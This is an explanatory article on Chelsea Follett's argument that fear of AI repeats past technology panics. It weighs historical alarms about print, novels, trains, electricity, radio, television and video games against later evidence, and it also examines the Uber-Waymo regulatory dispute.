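# Chelsea Follett's argument that fear of AI repeats earlier panics over new technology

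## Who Chelsea Follett is and where the argument appeared

Chelsea Follett is a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. She works on Human Progress, a Cato project that publishes data and essays on long-run improvements in living conditions, and she writes mostly about how people lived before industrialization. Drawing on that work, she argues that people have resisted new technology throughout history and that the present fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is another case of this resistance.

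Follett made the argument in 2026, shortly before her second book came out, in *Progress is the Exception, Not the Rule*, an episode of Jim O'Shaughnessy's podcast Infinite Loops. O'Shaughnessy asked her to name the biggest roadblock facing people who argue for progress and innovation. She answered, "I think right now the big battle is probably fear of AI."

Follett began by conceding that innovation in a free market usually hurts someone. It brings creative destruction, in which an innovation produces general gains but ruins some existing businesses and jobs. She gave the example of Uber and Lyft, which once had to fight the rules that protected taxi firms and now, she said, try to use regulation against Waymo's self-driving cars. She then argued that people have fought new things throughout history and that the resistance to AI is "just another manifestation" of that habit. She attributed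 it to a psychological bias against change and to the interests of incumbents, meaning the firms, trades or authorities whose position a new technology threatens.

Follett's claim is broad, but she made it in a short spoken answer and did not say which fears of AI she meant. The taxi example fits the fear of losing work or market share. It has less to do with loss of control, the risk that AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose and cannot stop them from pursuing, because a person can fear that without having a business to protect.

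Straight after Follett's answer, O'Shaughnessy brought up the portrait artists who resented photography and the pictures of dead birds around early radio towers. He also drew a fairly moderate lesson from fire and electricity, which were dangerous but which people kept using, with safety rules and fire escapes. Follett said she agreed with him but discussed none of these cases herself. Her own examples, from earlier in the conversation, were mostly failed prophecies of doom, above all the alarm over population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. She thought that alarm "somewhat understandable" because the world's population was growing at a rate nobody had seen before. Overpopulation is not a technology, and she was not talking about AI at that point. She concluded that people may be prone to predicting catastrophe.

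### Cato, Human Progress and the two books

The Cato Institute's profile, *Chelsea Follett*, lists columns in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *USA Today*, among others, as well as a bachelor's degree in government and English and a master's in foreign affairs. Her argument about AI therefore relies on the history of panics over new technology, and she offers no technical account of what AI systems can or cannot do.

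Her first book, *Centers of Progress* (2023), looks at forty cities, from ancient Athens to Hangzhou under the Song dynasty. She argues that at their most creative they shared peace, a large population, openness to trade and foreign ideas, and social, intellectual and economic freedom. She gave O'Shaughnessy the example of Amsterdam, where Thomas Hobbes could publish work that no press in any other European city would print. She said such freedom is rare in history and often does not last. If she is right, a society that habitually blocks new things could lose much more than the one technology it fears.

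The second book, *The Grim Old Days* (Follett, 2026), describes the preindustrial world before those gains, with its bloodletting, filth and famine, to counter the idea that the Industrial Revolution did nothing for ordinary people. Cato published it in October 2026 and held a public forum on it on November 5. In the interview, Follett said that a London law of 1595 forbade a man to beat his wife or servants after nine at night because of the noise, and that for much of history parents could expect half their children or more to die before adulthood. She also said that doctors delivered her first child by emergency caesarean and found the umbilical cord wrapped four times around the baby's neck. Before modern surgery, she said, the baby would probably have died.

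None of this is about AI, but Follett told O'Shaughnessy that the current nostalgia for the distant past, which she sees on both the far left and the far right, comes partly from anxiety about digital life and the rise of AI. She hopes that attacking this nostalgia will also weaken the fears that draw on it. The book therefore addresses the fear of AI indirectly, and its evidence concerns how people lived, rather than what they feared from new machines or whether they were right. Living standards can rise enormously over two centuries even if some warnings about particular inventions were sound.

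Follett also does not think that progress is automatic. Critics often accuse her of encouraging complacency, which she rejects, arguing that people's choices and the institutions they build decide whether things keep getting better. In the case of AI, she is concerned that people will obstruct something valuable, but she does not promise that it will turn out well whatever anyone does.

She also writes a Substack newsletter, Past Imperfect. She launched it on August 11, 2025, with *Welcome to Past Imperfect* (Follett, 2025), to show "the past's forgotten horrors". At the time she was a policy analyst at Cato and managing editor of Human Progress, which has its own newsletter, Doomslayer.

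### What a technology panic is

A technology panic is widespread alarm that a new technology will corrupt, injure or ruin people, out of proportion to the harm that follows. Writers were applying the idea to AI well before Follett's interview. Grady and Castro called the reaction to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) a familiar "tech panic" in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a May 2023 paper from the Center for Data Innovation. They wrote that exaggerated worries had crowded out reasonable discussion, and that policymakers should put off any new law aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria died down.

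The last clause of the definition is hard to apply because nobody can compare an alarm with the harm that follows until enough time has passed to see whether any harm occurs. Calling the fear of AI a panic in 2023, or in 2026, is therefore a forecast.

The psychologist Amy Orben's account of how such panics unfold does not rely on hindsight in the same way. Jason Feifer interviewed her in a 2020 podcast episode, *What Will We Fear Next*, about what she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panic, after the figure in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill forever. Orben had spent three years at Oxford studying social media and teenagers when she found a 1941 medical article about children addicted to radio, which seemed to her like the same conversation she had been having.

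In her account, the cycle starts when a new technology changes how people behave, especially people seen as vulnerable, such as children. People then connect the change to a larger worry they already have. Feifer's example is pinball, which Americans in the 1950s linked to juvenile delinquency. Journalists take up the story, voters press politicians to act, and politicians find it convenient to blame a manufacturer rather than their own policies or voters. Scientists, who get money and attention, treat the technology as wholly new and start from nothing. Orben estimates that good research takes five to seven years longer than the technology allows. In the meantime, reporters and politicians pick up early, shaky findings, no consensus forms, and everybody moves on when the next technology arrives.

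In January 2019 Orben and a co-author revisited the early findings in a study of data on more than 350,000 adolescents. They counted some 600 million defensible ways to analyse the data. A researcher who picks just one can find something alarming, so they ran a great many and looked at the results together. Technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the differences in young people's well-being, about as much as eating potatoes. This is strong evidence against a large average effect, but it does not rule out serious harm to some children. Orben was uncomfortable when writers of parenting books rang her for advice, because parents could not use her averages to decide what to do about one child.

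The cycle is a theory of attention, and a founded alarm (a warning that proved right, or whose harm people averted only by acting on it) could pass through every stage. Orben wants researchers to start collecting data at the first sign of the next alarm, some years before politicians get involved, and does not conclude that people should ignore it.

### The Pessimists Archive

Feifer's episode was part of the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old press clippings about fears of things that were then new. It supplies much of the material for arguments like Follett's, and its makers call a look back at those fears "the best antidote to fear of the new". The project was founded by Louis Anslow, described in Freethink's contributor note, *Louis Anslow*, as a writer and technologist. Feifer, the editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine, worked with him and hosted the podcast, which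 Feifer later renamed Build for Tomorrow. The archive continues as a website and a newsletter.

In *Why do we keep panicking over tech*, an opinion piece for the *Washington Post*, Feifer (2018) wrote that the two men had spent years reading about dozens of innovations that people now take for granted. They had concluded that nobody foresees an innovation's long-term effects very well, and that "the impact is almost never as bad as predicted". Feifer acknowledged that the fears of his own day might turn out to be justified.

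For the 2020 episode, Feifer asked two guests what would alarm people in five to ten years, and both named AI first. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had spent that morning conducting mock interviews with GPT-3, OpenAI's text-generating model, and was worried about what such a system could do in an election. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation and a professed optimist, compared the effect of fast-moving technologies on slow companies to the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Feifer acknowledged that people would lose their jobs and that new ones might not come at once. Human Progress, Follett's project, republished the full transcript, which includes both the claim that fear comes in cycles and a fairly sober list of what AI might disrupt.

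Since then the archive has become a standard reference for people who think the alarm over AI is overdone. The Pessimists Archive's newsletter carries praise from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who used its history to argue that the present panic "is not even the first for AI", and from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wondered whether statements about human extinction would one day join the exhibits. Anslow has talked about AI in much the same spirit. *The only AI fear to take seriously*, the Rational Optimist Society's interview with him, compares the panic over AI to earlier ones over the Walkman, coffee and chess, though its title implies that one fear deserves attention.

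The archive openly favors new technology. Its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", and in 2020 the Charles Koch Institute, which funded work on embracing innovation, paid part of the podcast's costs. TechFreedom's *Seeing the Silver Lining in the Current Techlash* (2019), a podcast episode with the institute's director of technology policy, had already recommended the show. The Koch credit covers only the podcast and is not evidence that Human Progress received the same funding. The archive and Human Progress are more firmly linked through the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has endorsed the archive and, as Follett mentioned to O'Shaughnessy, sits on Human Progress's advisory board.

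### AI in Follett's other work and at Cato

On November 13, 2026, eight days after the forum on Follett's book, Cato published a commentary by Rikki Schlott that also compares AI with earlier technologies. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, and offers history as a guide. The rest of the title, about technology making lives better, is close to the message of *The Grim Old Days*, but the essay is Schlott's and shouldn't be taken as Follett's view.

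Human Progress's author page for Follett includes a 2026 podcast episode in which she talked with Kristian Stout about what is holding back AI innovation and why slowing it down could be harmful. This is the practical side of her position. People who act on a groundless fear give up the technology's benefits, and nobody sees the loss because those benefits never arrive. The example she gave O'Shaughnessy was the self-driving car, which she expects to reduce road deaths significantly. If it does, each year of delay would mean more deaths.

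In another 2026 piece on the same page, Follett argues that smartphones did not start the decline in dating and fertility and may help reverse it. Her reasoning resembles Orben's on social media, in that both describe people blaming the newest and most visible thing for a trend with a longer history. A decline that began before smartphones cannot have started because of them, but its starting date does not show whether they made it steeper.

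## What was feared in the past and what happened

Arguments like Follett's often cite the printing press, novels, trains, electricity, radio, television and video games. In her interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, she did not describe how people received any of them. He brought up radio and electricity, and she mentioned electricity only as an improvement that people fortunately appreciate. Accounts of the old alarms come mostly from the Pessimists Archive, from Human Progress pages that draw on it, and from journalists. Critics usually predicted several harms at once, some absurd and some sensible, so judging them fairly means considering each prediction separately.

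### The printing press

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts a monk's appeal against printers in the early 1470s. Filippo de Strata, a scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, appealed to the Doge, the head of the republic, against the printers who had recently set up in the city. He complained that they sold sexually suggestive books so cheaply that anyone could buy them, and that young girls were learning sin from Ovid. He also complained that the Italian writer "lives like a beast in a stall" while printers guzzled wine. His monastery earned much of its income from manuscripts that the monks copied and illustrated by hand.

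The Doge ignored de Strata, who was roughly right about the facts. Print made books cheap, put erotic verse into more hands and eventually destroyed most of the trade in hand-copied books. Whether reading Ovid harmed girls is a moral question that later evidence cannot settle. But de Strata missed the gains from printing. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The cities with presses had not been growing faster beforehand, but they grew by about 60 percentage points more over the next century.

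Print also helped to spread religious conflict, which was far more serious than cheap copies of Ovid. O'Shaughnessy himself credited the press with Luther's Reformation. He said Germany's many small states had no central censor, whereas the English crown gave one company a monopoly on printing in 1557. He presented this as a success for freedom, and in many ways it was. The economist Jared Rubin tested the link between print and the Reformation in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), using a city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to separate the effect of the press from other differences between cities. He estimated that a city with a press by 1500 was at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The wars that followed the religious split killed millions of people. Print was only one cause among several, but a warning of a century of religious war would have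 been more accurate than the one de Strata gave the Doge.

People supposedly also feared that print would make them stop remembering things. Coye Cheshire, a Berkeley scholar, mentions this fear in Collectors Weekly's *Don't Panic*, and writers often trace it back to Plato's attack on writing. Transformer lists Plato and Socrates as two separate critics, although the complaint about forgetfulness comes from a speech Plato wrote for Socrates in the *Phaedrus*. Susan Sauvé Meyer, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Feifer that people cite the passage more than they read it. On her reading, Plato was warning against mistaking reading for understanding, which is still good advice.

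### Novels

The example of the attack on novels comes from a Pessimists Archive podcast episode that Human Progress republished. In *On Novel Reading* (1778), the English essayist Vicesimus Knox complained that parents kept young people away from the corruptions of the world and then let them read whatever they liked. He wrote that novels "pollute the heart in the recesses of the closet", meaning in private. He also suspected that the rapid increase in novels had made his age more corrupt than the one before, though he had no measure of corruption in either.

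In 1797 an anonymous writer claimed that a woman's novel reading had led to her disgrace, and that her parents had died early from grief over it. The article ran in the *Monthly Mirror*, a magazine about manners and the theatre, not in a British medical journal as Feifer says. In an 1818 letter, Thomas Jefferson called novels a poison because he thought they left the mind unwilling to take in plain fact.

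Catherine Golden, a professor of English at Skidmore College, told Feifer that nineteenth-century doctors believed a woman had a limited stock of energy, which she needed for survival and childbearing, while a man's was unlimited. The doctors thought reading used up that energy, so too much fiction could make a woman infertile, drive her mad or kill her. Feifer found a doctor who reported a case of incurable insanity from novels in 1852. Thirty years later John Harvey Kellogg, one of the inventors of cornflakes, compared reading novels to opium. Newspapers also blamed cheap adventure stories for crime. In 1883 the *New York Times* reported that two boys who had shot a streetcar driver were addicted to dime novels.

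The medical predictions were false. Novel reading became nearly universal among educated women without an epidemic of madness or infertility, and the theory of limited female energy had no basis in physiology. In Gillespie's interview *Pessimists Archive Podcaster Jason Feifer Debunks Past Panics*, Feifer wondered whether people believed in these dangers or disliked the access to the wider world that novels gave women.

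The moral predictions are harder to dismiss. Critics feared that novels would make women dissatisfied and eager for things they could not have. Leslie Butler, a historian at Dartmouth College, told Feifer that many scholars think novels taught readers empathy and were part of the change in feeling that accompanied the anti-slavery movement and early ideas of human rights. If they are right, critics such as Knox were correct that fiction changes its readers but wrong to call the change damage. Historians still dispute how much novels contributed. In a 2018 analysis of fourteen experiments, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir found that reading fiction improved people's grasp of other minds by about 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect that would be hard to notice in any single reader.

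The fear of imitation also had some basis. Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1775 because officials thought its hero's suicide would inspire others. Historians have confirmed only a handful of such cases, but in 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides rose after prominent newspaper reports of a suicide, and he named the pattern after Goethe's book. His data covered news reports and do not show that novels had the same effect.

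### Trains and electricity

Human Progress' *Pessimism in historical perspective* covers cars, lifts and bicycles but leaves out railways, which were also feared. In March 1825 the *Quarterly Review* ran an unsigned article, which scholars attribute to the Admiralty official John Barrow, that ridiculed the idea of locomotives going twice as fast as stagecoaches. The writer thought passengers would as soon let someone fire them off on a rocket. He wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour, the highest speed he considered safe.

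Within five years trains were carrying passengers at several times that speed, and the human body tolerated it well. Writers on nervous disease kept looking for damage. In *American Nervousness* (1881), the neurologist George Beard blamed his patients' exhaustion on steam power, the telegraph, newspapers, science and "the mental activity of women". He compared the nervous system to an electric circuit with too many lamps, and other doctors described women readers in a similar way. No later research has supported the idea that ordinary train travel or electric technology drives people mad.

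John Eric Erichsen, a London surgeon, had a better case. He argued in 1866 that railway collisions could injure the spine and leave passengers with nervous symptoms long afterwards, even when they had no visible wound. Herbert Page, a surgeon who worked for a railway company, replied in 1883 that fright explained many of these cases. The patients were ill under either explanation. Page's employer had an interest in smaller compensation claims, but doctors came to accept that terror alone can cause lasting illness.

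The danger of collision was plain from the beginning. On the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, a locomotive ran over and killed the politician William Huskisson. In 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, the crew of a stalled excursion train uncoupled ten carriages, which rolled back downhill and hit the train behind, killing about 80 people. The carriages' brakes had failed because they depended on a vacuum that the engine maintained. Parliament passed a law the same year requiring automatic brakes, which come on by themselves if a train divides, and block signalling, which keeps two trains from occupying the same stretch of line. In 1901 no passenger died in a train accident in Britain.

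The United States followed a similar path. A federal law of 1893 required air brakes and automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to stand between moving cars to join them. In 1911 Congress required regular inspections of locomotive boilers, which could burst and scald or kill the crew. Engineers and inspectors prevented a great many of the deaths that Barrow's speed limit would have prevented, while keeping the speed that gave railways most of their value.

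The best-known alarm about electricity came from Thomas Edison, who sold a direct-current system that competed with alternating current. In October 1889 a live wire killed John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, above a crowded street in Manhattan. The next month Edison published *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, in which he predicted more deaths from high-voltage alternating current, argued that burying the wires would only move the danger into manholes and houses, and said he would like to prohibit alternating current.

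In *On Thomas Edison, Technophobia, and Social Media Criticism*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that nobody at the time took Edison for an enemy of electricity. He was arguing about how it should develop, and though he was wrong to prefer direct current, he was right that the wires killed people. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national code for electrical wiring in 1897, and laboratories began testing equipment for fire and shock. Later versions required grounding and, from the 1970s, devices that cut the current within a fraction of a second when it leaks, for instance through a person. Alternating current won, and it became tolerably safe because people took the hazard seriously.

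### Radio

Radio is the most established example in this literature. Human Progress, drawing on the Pessimists Archive, reports that pessimists in the 1930s thought radio would threaten democracy and ruin childhood. Axios' *We've always been afraid of technology* (2017), which also draws on the archive, includes a 1927 report that blamed radio for a murder. According to Transformer, the popular press expected radio to make children stay indoors, neglect their studies and grow up physically weak and socially undeveloped.

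A 1941 article by the paediatrician Mary Preston prompted Amy Orben to think about cycles of panic. Preston had studied several hundred children aged six to sixteen and judged that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime stories. She could not separate the effect of the programmes from everything else in the children's lives, and radio had reached nearly every American home before anyone designed a study that could. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn calculated that Americans had gained nearly 14 points on IQ tests between 1932 and 1978. That gain rules out a general decline in young people's mental abilities, but radio could still have done some harm that larger improvements in schooling and health concealed.

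The fear that radio would endanger democracy, which Human Progress presents as an example of pessimism, was partly right, because radio did endanger democracy when the wrong people controlled it. Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), compared German districts with better and worse radio reception. Radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled the broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor and his party took control of them, radio helped the Nazis win votes and recruit members. In a 2014 study of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, David Yanagizawa-Drott used gaps in reception caused by the country's hills to estimate the effect of one station's broadcasts, and attributed about a tenth of the participation in the violence to them.

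Two smaller fears also had some basis. By 1936 some American cities had banned car radios because they distracted drivers and could drown out fire-engine sirens. Littlewood (2020), in *Moral outrage about new technology risks making us a prisoner of the past*, calls the claim about sirens "unfounded and preposterous" but offers no evidence against it, and a loud radio in a closed car can mask sounds from outside. The dead birds that O'Shaughnessy mentioned were real too. Travis Longcore and colleagues estimated in 2012 that communication towers kill about 6.8 million birds a year in the United States and Canada. The birds die from hitting the towers and their supporting cables, so anyone who blamed poisoned air was wrong about the cause.

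### Television and video games

Littlewood, then the head of a free-market think tank in London, also quotes an unnamed expert as saying in 1965 that television "might hurt radio, conversation, reading and the patterns of family living". The American writer Marie Winn made a fuller case in *The Plug-In Drug* (1977), arguing that watching television harmed small children, whatever the programme, because it took the place of play, talk and reading.

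Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested that idea in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008). The American government stopped issuing licences for new television stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years before others for reasons largely unrelated to their children. Gentzkow and Shapiro matched the date of each city's first station to the test scores of more than half a million pupils in a 1965 national survey. They compared children who had television from infancy with children of the same age who got it later, and estimated that each extra year of television before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. This effect is practically zero, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. The gains were larger for children whose families did not speak English at home or whose mothers had little schooling,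 perhaps because television exposed them to language they would not otherwise have heard.

This is strong evidence about American television in the 1950s, but it does not apply to all later television. In a 2019 study that used the uneven spread of cable television across Norway, Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed found that more exposure to commercial channels in childhood lowered boys' cognitive ability and their chances of finishing high school. They think light entertainment crowded out more demanding activities, as Winn had argued. In another study of the early American stations (2006), Gentzkow found that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which supports the 1965 expert's point about radio and reading. He also attributed to television between a quarter and a half of the fall in voter turnout since the 1950s.

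Video games appear on both lists, and Human Progress counts them among the technologies that pessimists got banned at least in part. The Pessimists Archive's founder, Anslow, recalls a surgeon general's warning that Pac-Man could make children violent. The surgeon general was C. Everett Koop, who told an audience in Pittsburgh in November 1982 that games were addicting young people and taught them to kill and destroy. He admitted that he had no scientific evidence but expected it soon. The next day he issued a statement calling the remarks his personal judgment.

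Researchers have since gathered a great deal of evidence on violent video games and aggression. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, along with a parent or carer for each. The teenagers listed the games they had recently played, and the researchers used official age ratings to measure how violent those games were. The parents and carers rated how aggressively the teenagers had behaved, so this measure did not depend on the teenagers' own accounts. The researchers fixed their analysis before collecting the data so that they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. They found no significant association between playing violent games and aggression.

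Other researchers find that violent video games have a small effect on aggression. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. After adjusting for the players' earlier aggression and other differences between them, they found a standardized effect of about 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 studies and got about 0.06, which they considered too small to matter. Either figure accounts for less than one percent of the differences in aggression among young people. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, notes in a law review article that he had earlier pointed to falls in youth murder, robbery and assault. Crime has many causes, so the trend cannot show that games are harmless, but it is hard to reconcile with a large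 effect.

Anslow accurately writes that officials' warnings about games "were never proven true". Feifer's claim that scientific studies have disproved the link to violence is too strong, because researchers still disagree about a small effect. Koop predicted a much larger effect, which did not occur.

### Which alarms were right

| Technology | Alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | De Strata, 1470s: cheap erotic books, ruin of scribes | Partly right; the moral harm cannot be judged |
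| Novels | Knox, 1778, and later doctors: corruption, madness, infertility | Medical claims false; moral claims cannot be judged |
| Trains | Barrow, 1825: unsafe above nine miles an hour | Partly right; crashes were real, the speed limit needless |
| Electricity | Edison, 1889: deaths from alternating current | Partly right; the danger was real, a ban needless |
| Radio | Preston, 1941: addiction and harm to children | Cannot be judged; the separate fear for democracy was partly right |
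| Television | Winn, 1977: damage to children's minds | False for early American television, partly right for Norwegian cable |
| Video games | Koop, 1982: violent children | False as a large effect; a small one remains in dispute |

The main alarm was false for two of the technologies (novels and video games), partly right for four (print, trains, electricity and television) and impossible to judge for one (radio). Choosing other critics would change this count. A doctor's fear of railway madness would make the alarm about trains false, and a critic's warning about Nazi broadcasting would make the alarm about radio possible to judge. Warnings about physical injury held up best, while predictions that stories or games would derange their audience failed most clearly. Complaints about morals were the hardest to settle because the two sides disagreed about what counts as harm.

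## Why Follett thinks people resist new technology

Follett told Jim O'Shaughnessy that resistance to new technology comes from a bias against change and from incumbents, and that anxiety about AI feeds a nostalgia for "a past that never was". Nostalgia is then partly a result of the fear. It can add to the resistance only if people who idealize the past become more opposed to AI as a result, which is plausible, but she gave no evidence for it.

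### The bias against change

Follett cited no studies of this bias, but psychologists have found something like it. For *Longer Is Better* (2010), Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall told people that acupuncture was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old. People approved of acupuncture more the older they thought it was. They also liked the taste of a chocolate more when they believed it had been on sale for longer.

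A preference of this kind could make people wary of any new machine, but wariness is much milder than panic. The preference also cannot explain why some new things cause alarm and others don't. Follett said that there is great market demand for self-driving cars, so the same public can both want a new technology and resist it.

Many past alarms were about children, and the research fits these better. John Protzko and Jonathan Schooler surveyed 3,458 American adults for *Kids These Days* (2019) and found that adults tend to see children as declining in the qualities the adults themselves have. Well-read adults were especially likely to think that children no longer enjoy reading, and authoritarian adults that children no longer respect their elders. Protzko and Schooler think that adults remember the children of their youth as being like their own adult selves, so today's children compare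 badly. Adults who already believe that children are getting worse may readily blame the newest medium, but this is an inference, since Protzko and Schooler asked about children and not about technology.

### Nostalgia

Follett said that people have always longed for an earlier age, and pointed to a line in the Old Testament that warns against asking why former days were better. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert studied a version of this nostalgia in *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023). They collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most people said that morals had declined.

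Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that had asked people, year after year, how those around them behaved at the time. If morals had been falling, the later answers should have been worse, but they hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones.

This supports Follett's view that people see declines that never happened. However, Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents thought the decline had started in their own lifetimes, and saw none in the decades before they were born. The same mechanism therefore cannot easily explain a longing for the Middle Ages.

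Follett has a simpler explanation for how people view the distant past: they don't know what it was like. She gave the example of the common belief that medieval peasants had more leisure than modern workers, which she traced to an estimate that the historian Gregory Clark later revised. She also said that people forget a problem once it is solved. Few people in rich countries have met anyone who had polio, so few appreciate the vaccine. *The Grim Old Days* may well correct this ignorance, but a reader could accept everything in the book and still expect AI to take their job.

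### Why each alarm starts from nothing

Amy Orben emphasizes institutions more than human nature. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), she argues that research starts over with each new medium because psychologists have no theory they can carry over from the last one. They study radio, television or social media separately, so they learn little about the next medium from decades of work on the last.

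In his interview with Orben, Feifer also blamed technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main force shaping society. A researcher with this belief who finds that depressed teenagers use Facebook more may conclude that Facebook made them depressed. But the teenagers may have been already depressed and turned to Facebook for company, in which case taking it away could make things worse.

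Feifer also brought up the Senate's 1950s investigation of comic books, in which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham testified that the comics contributed to many cases of juvenile delinquency. In 2012, nearly sixty years after the hearings, the library science scholar Carol Tilley reported that Wertham had altered and combined his young patients' accounts.

Grady and Castro describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages: early trust, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. Their explanation is closer to Follett's, because they blame people who profit from the alarm. Campaigners raise money from it, journalists gain readers, and threatened industries often "lead the charge". But a justified alarm could never complete the cycle, because in the last two stages the public discovers that the fears were exaggerated. Grady and Castro expect the fear of AI to fade in the same way and advise lawmakers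 to wait, whereas Orben wants evidence sooner.

Grady and Castro use recorded music as an example, and call musicians' fears for their jobs clearly unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. Yet the American Federation of Musicians, the players' union, counts about 22,000 theatre jobs lost when sound films replaced the orchestras that had accompanied silent ones. Studios created only a few hundred jobs in return. In 1942 the union stopped its members from making records until it won royalties. The musicians were incumbents with an obvious interest in resisting the new technology, and many of them did lose their work.

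### Taxis, Uber and Waymo

Follett's main example of incumbents begins with the taxi trade, which used regulation against Uber and Lyft. Taxi drivers had reason to worry, since Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey (2018) found that when Uber entered an American city, the earnings of drivers employed by taxi firms fell by about 10 percent. Two Uber employees, Peter Cohen and Jonathan Hall, and three academic economists estimated in 2016 that Uber's cheapest service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. Both results fit Follett's account of creative destruction.

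Follett's claim that the ride-hailing firms now try to block self-driving cars is largely right for Uber. According to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*, Uber has lobbied in Washington, D.C., and New Jersey for "hybrid networks", in which any company offering driverless rides must also offer human drivers. One New Jersey draft would have reserved 85 percent of rides for human drivers for three years. This would badly hurt Waymo, whose service provides more than 500,000 rides a week without human drivers.

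These reports do not show Lyft asking for the same rule, but drivers for both companies have protested. Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026) describes about two dozen drivers and supporters calling for stricter oversight in San Francisco.

Uber also stands to gain from the technology. Sellers (2026) reports in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that Uber has put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in self-driving companies. It has also offered Waymo's cars through its app in Atlanta. "Block" is a little too strong a word, because Uber wants driverless cars to succeed on terms that keep it as the intermediary between passengers and cars.

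Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it is not a small newcomer facing a giant. *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the company spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June, close to what Uber spent. Waymo backed a bill to allow driverless taxis in Washington, but a council committee killed it on November 12, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026).

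Follett's case against delay depends on the cars being much safer than human drivers. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
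| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo took the crash rates for human drivers from police records in the five places where it operates, left out freeways, and adjusted for the areas its cars use most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to police. The company has an interest in the result, but it relies on crash reports that federal rules require and that other researchers can check.

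An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers' 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Follett stressed deaths, but the evidence on them is weaker. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo did not cause that crash, which shows why small numbers of deaths are hard to interpret.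 The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, which is roughly what Follett claimed.

Uber also argues that driverless cars will put people out of work, a concern that safety does not resolve. Its policy chief, Javi Correoso, told the Washington council that each car displaces roughly four drivers. Uber has an incentive to choose a high figure. But *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!* (Denning, 2026) recounts that Waymo's representative conceded at a July hearing that there would be job losses "like with any other technological shift". Both companies therefore expect drivers to lose work, though they disagree about what the law should do. The failed bill would have charged operators 15 cents a mile. Ride AI, an industry newsletter, reports that part of the money would have gone to retraining workers.

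### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. People now use their name for anyone who fears technology, but the journalist Brian Merchant argues that they understood it well. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he points out that many of them worked at home on machines they had modified themselves. The stocking makers objected to wide frames, which let less skilled workers produce cloth quickly and stitch it into stockings that soon fell apart. Merchant adds that factory owners ignored laws requiring a seven-year apprenticeship, and that the workers did not want to spend ten hours a day in a factory.

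The Yorkshire Luddites were mostly croppers, who raised and trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. They had an interest in stopping shearing machines, and they predicted fairly accurately what the machines would do to them. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson reports that in 1817, after the machines had spread, 1,170 of 3,378 Yorkshire croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work. The end of the war with France had also hurt trade, so machines may not account for every lost job.

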